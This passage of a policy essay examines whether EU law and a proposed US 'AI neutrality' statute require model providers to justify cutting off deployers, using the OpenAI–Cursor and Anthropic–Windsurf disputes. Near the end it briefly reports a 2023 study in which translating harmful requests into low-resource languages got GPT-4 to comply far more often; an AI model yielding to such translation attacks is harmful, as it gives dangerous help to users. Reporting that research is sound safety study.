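Two EU laws require some online companies to explain themselves when they drop a customer. Neither fits a model API well.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers hosting services, which store information at a customer's request. If a host suspends an account because the customer's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, which are hosts that also spread their users' content to the public, must also run a free complaints system that doesn't leave decisions to software alone, and must deal with outside dispute bodies. Small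 companies are exempt from these additional duties.

In a simple API call, the deployer sends text and the provider returns an answer. The provider may keep a copy for 30 days to look for abuse, but it does so for its own purposes, not at the deployer's request. The deployer has a better case if it keeps files, saved conversations or a fine-tuned model on the provider's servers. Even then, the provider is hardly an online platform, because it doesn't publish the material. The deployer could therefore demand reasons but not a complaints system. The point seems untested in court.

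A court's ruling would not matter to most offshore deployers, because the Act protects only customers established or located in the EU. FoloToy, which is in Singapore, could not use it.

The platform-to-business regulation of 2019 gives more protection to the companies it covers. A platform must give reasons when it restricts a business, and normally 30 days' notice before it ends the service. Larger platforms must also handle complaints and name mediators. But the regulation concerns services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, such as marketplaces and app stores. A model provider supplies part of the toy but doesn't connect the toymaker with the parents who buy it. The regulation also protects only businesses established in the EU. The Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025.

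| Customer that loses access | Reasons under the Digital Services Act? | Reasons under the platform-to-business regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore toymaker using an API | No | No |
| Paris tutoring company that only sends text through an API | Probably not | No |
| The same company, storing its pupils' essays with the provider | Probably, if the ban is because of the essays | No |
| Paris company selling to consumers through an app store | Yes | Yes |

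So when Amazon removes a German company's AI toy from its European store for breaking Amazon's rules, it has to tell the company why. Under either law, the provider whose model the toy runs on can usually switch the toy off without giving the company a reason.

### When the customer belongs to a rival

Unlike most public regulators, large AI providers sell the same products as the companies they regulate, especially in software for programmers. OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells Claude Code, and both also supply models to independent coding tools that compete with these products. When such a provider cuts off a coding tool, it may be enforcing its rules, weakening a competitor, or both.

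Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, the best-known of these tools, on 14 August 2026. SpaceX had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in February, so it already owned the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's. According to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026), Cursor had since July been offering a Grok model built with SpaceX's AI division.

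On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed to end access on 12 November. It would not provide any new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company made this decision because it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX will keep to its terms. It says that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. For the admission, OpenAI links to a press report about distillation.

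This is a serious reason, because a supplier doesn't have to wait for the same people to break a third contract. But *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026), an account by the marketing blog Digital Matters, points out that OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything. OpenAI was acting on a prediction about Cursor's new owner.

OpenAI had other reasons to want Cursor weaker. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research company IDC, argues that the withdrawal strengthened Codex and made access to models a competitive weapon. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued it and lost in May. A public official who sold a rival product and had just come out of a lawsuit with the owner would have had to let someone else decide the case.

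In most other respects, OpenAI treated Cursor better than it treated FoloToy. It published its reasons and gave 76 days' notice, which it said was the most the contract allowed. Cursor had negotiated that contract individually, and a small developer on standard terms has no comparable agreement. Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It extended the deadline when 12 November arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the whole GPT-6 family. According to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026), OpenAI says that the agreement includes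 stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and that technical work by both companies made it possible.

The threat may have worked as a regulator's threat should, by getting SpaceX to accept safeguards that it might otherwise have refused. Or a milder remedy may have been available all along, in which case OpenAI should have asked for it before announcing a cut-off. The public can't easily tell which is right without seeing the safeguards. Either way, SpaceX was large enough to bargain. Cursor was also able to wait, since OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its traffic, according to its chief executive, and Anthropic had promised it more computing power for Claude.

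Windsurf, another coding tool, had less time. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said more plainly that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the case in detail.

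OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition acquired the rest of the company. Anthropic had therefore cut off a customer over a sale to a rival that never took place. A hearing might have prevented the cutoff, or at least led Anthropic to wait until the sale closed, as OpenAI later did with Cursor.

In January 2026, Anthropic also blocked outside coding tools that had been imitating Claude Code to run on customers' monthly subscriptions. Its filters banned some users by mistake, and the company said it would reverse those bans. Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason to block the tools, because a subscription costs a flat fee and a heavy user could get far more out of it than the same money would buy through the API. But the block also made Claude Code the main way to write software on a Claude subscription.

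At about the same time, xAI's engineers lost access to Claude inside Cursor. xAI was a customer of Cursor, which was a customer of Anthropic, so Anthropic had blocked a competitor that it didn't serve directly. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of its role as a gatekeeper. Yet a provider needs the same power to stop one dangerous user without cutting off the whole app, which is why OpenAI encourages deployers to label their users' requests.

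### AI neutrality

In a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law against such conduct. They borrow from net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not favour some websites over others. A model provider could not discriminate *unjustly or unreasonably* between *similarly situated* customers in price, speed, access or quality. The rule would also cover the provider's own products, so Anthropic could not give Claude Code faster service than an equivalent outside tool without a good reason.

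The draft statute would also ban providers outright from charging customers for switching to another model, favouring their own affiliates when computing power is scarce, or using confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. The proposal limits the reasons for which a provider may drop a customer, but the provider would not have to give that customer notice, an explanation or a hearing.

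The paper describes four routes to neutrality: an act of Congress, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission, court orders in antitrust cases, and voluntary promises by the companies. It presents an act of Congress as the best route and voluntary promises as unlikely to achieve much.

A duty to treat customers alike could make it harder to cut off harmful ones. The paper partly addresses this by proposing exceptions for unlawful activity, the AI efforts of hostile countries, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks.

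The draft clause meant to protect safety work is badly worded. It says that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", but a provider needs the law to permit this. The drafters presumably meant that nothing prohibits it, and a legislature could fix the mistake by changing a few words.

A repaired clause might still not cover careless deployers. FoloToy's bear was badly made, but it was not obviously malicious, fraudulent or illegal. OpenAI would have to rely on the main rule and argue that a toymaker whose bear talks about fetishes is not in the same situation as one whose bear doesn't. That argument ought to succeed, but FoloToy could reply that more than 20 other toymakers claimed to use OpenAI's models, that OpenAI sometimes only warns a toymaker, and that OpenAI had singled FoloToy out because of bad publicity.

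Legal costs could affect providers' behaviour even if they won every case. Suppose one in 20 deployers that lose access sues under the new law, and each case costs the provider $200,000 to defend. Each cut-off then costs the provider an expected $10,000 in legal fees. The companion app in the earlier examples brings in perhaps $3,650 a year in profit, so by dropping it the provider would lose that profit and also expect legal costs equal to nearly three years of it. A provider that cares only about money would keep serving a doubtful app.

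Legislators could address this by presuming that a cut-off is reasonable if the provider applied a published safety rule, told the customer which rule it was, and follows that rule in its own products. OpenAI could have met that test fairly easily with FoloToy, but Anthropic would have failed it with Windsurf because it cited no safety rule. OpenAI's case against Cursor would probably also fall outside the presumption, since it rested largely on fear of distillation, which threatens OpenAI's business more directly than its users. OpenAI would then have had to prove that its fear was reasonable, and Musk's testimony would have helped it do so.

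The draft also lets providers refuse any company "controlled by a foreign adversary". It takes its definition from the 2024 law on TikTok, which counts a company as controlled if people or firms from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea own as little as 20% of it. A Singapore deployer with a 48% Chinese stake would therefore get no protection.

The need for such a law depends on how much power providers have. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together take 88% of spending on model APIs. The usual objection is that leadership changes quickly, as it did when OpenAI's share fell from half of the market to about a quarter in two years. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a provider that leads only briefly can still have time to ruin a startup.

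Both sides have a point, but about different deployers. Toymakers hardly need a neutrality law's protection, because they can easily switch models. A company that depends on the best model needs it badly, but the threat of a cut-off is also most effective against that company. A neutrality law would be worth having for such companies if it let providers keep using that threat to enforce safety rules and stopped them only from using it against competitors.

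### Countries with nobody to call

SpaceX could negotiate with OpenAI, and Nayara could take Microsoft to court in Delhi. Australia's regulator can seek large penalties, so it could get Hugging Face to change its terms. Greece has little influence alone but has more as a member of the EU.

Most countries have neither a leading provider nor a regulator that providers worry about. If Paraguay ordered an American provider to explain why it had suspended a company in Asunción, the provider could ignore the order or stop serving Paraguay. It would lose very little money by leaving, but Paraguay's other developers would lose their access, so a government in that position has good reason not to demand an explanation.

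Developers in some countries are excluded regardless of their conduct. A company in Nicaragua or Myanmar can use OpenAI's API but not Anthropic's. An appeal form for banned accounts doesn't help such a company, because it has broken no rule, and Anthropic's list of supported countries doesn't explain each omission. The shutdown of June 2026 also cut off deployers regardless of their conduct. It affected deployers all over the world because of a decision in Washington, where most of them had no representative or vote.

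An American neutrality law might help some of these companies. The draft uses an antitrust statute's definition of "person", which includes foreign corporations, and it doesn't limit its protection to American customers. If Congress also let private parties sue, as the paper suggests it could, a toymaker in Belize would have a claim that EU law doesn't give it, though it would still need to pay an American lawyer.

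Users in such countries have the opposite problem, because they may need a provider to act and have no way to make it do so. Providers have acted quickly when a well-known organisation embarrassed them, and the organisations in the cases described earlier, such as PIRG, the *Guardian* and the BBC, are American or British. If a toy bear gives dangerous advice in Guaraní, which millions of Paraguayans speak, the problem is much less likely to come to the attention of a reporter to whom OpenAI will respond.

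The models' own safeguards have also been weaker in small languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English. Newer models are probably better, but a provider can't supervise conversations in languages its filters handle poorly.

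Providers have occasionally asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for how a model should behave. The participants had no say in which companies may use a model, or in what a provider should do when a foreign product hurts someone.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, went further in 2020 by setting up an Oversight Board with members from many countries. The board can overrule the company on individual posts and takes appeals from users anywhere. Meta funds it through a trust, and it decides only a few dozen cases a year, a tiny fraction of those it receives. But AI providers have far fewer deployers than Facebook has users, so a similar board for them could perhaps hear most of the serious cases in which a business lost access to its model, including those from countries whose governments can't help.

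Such a board would have to hear appeals from users as well as deployers. If only deployers could appeal, every case would be about whether the provider had been too harsh, and the provider would become lenient over time. The Digital Services Act avoids this on social media by letting people complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported. If users had the same right against a model provider, the girl in Athens could challenge a decision to leave her companion app running, and so could a girl in Asunción, where the Act doesn't apply.
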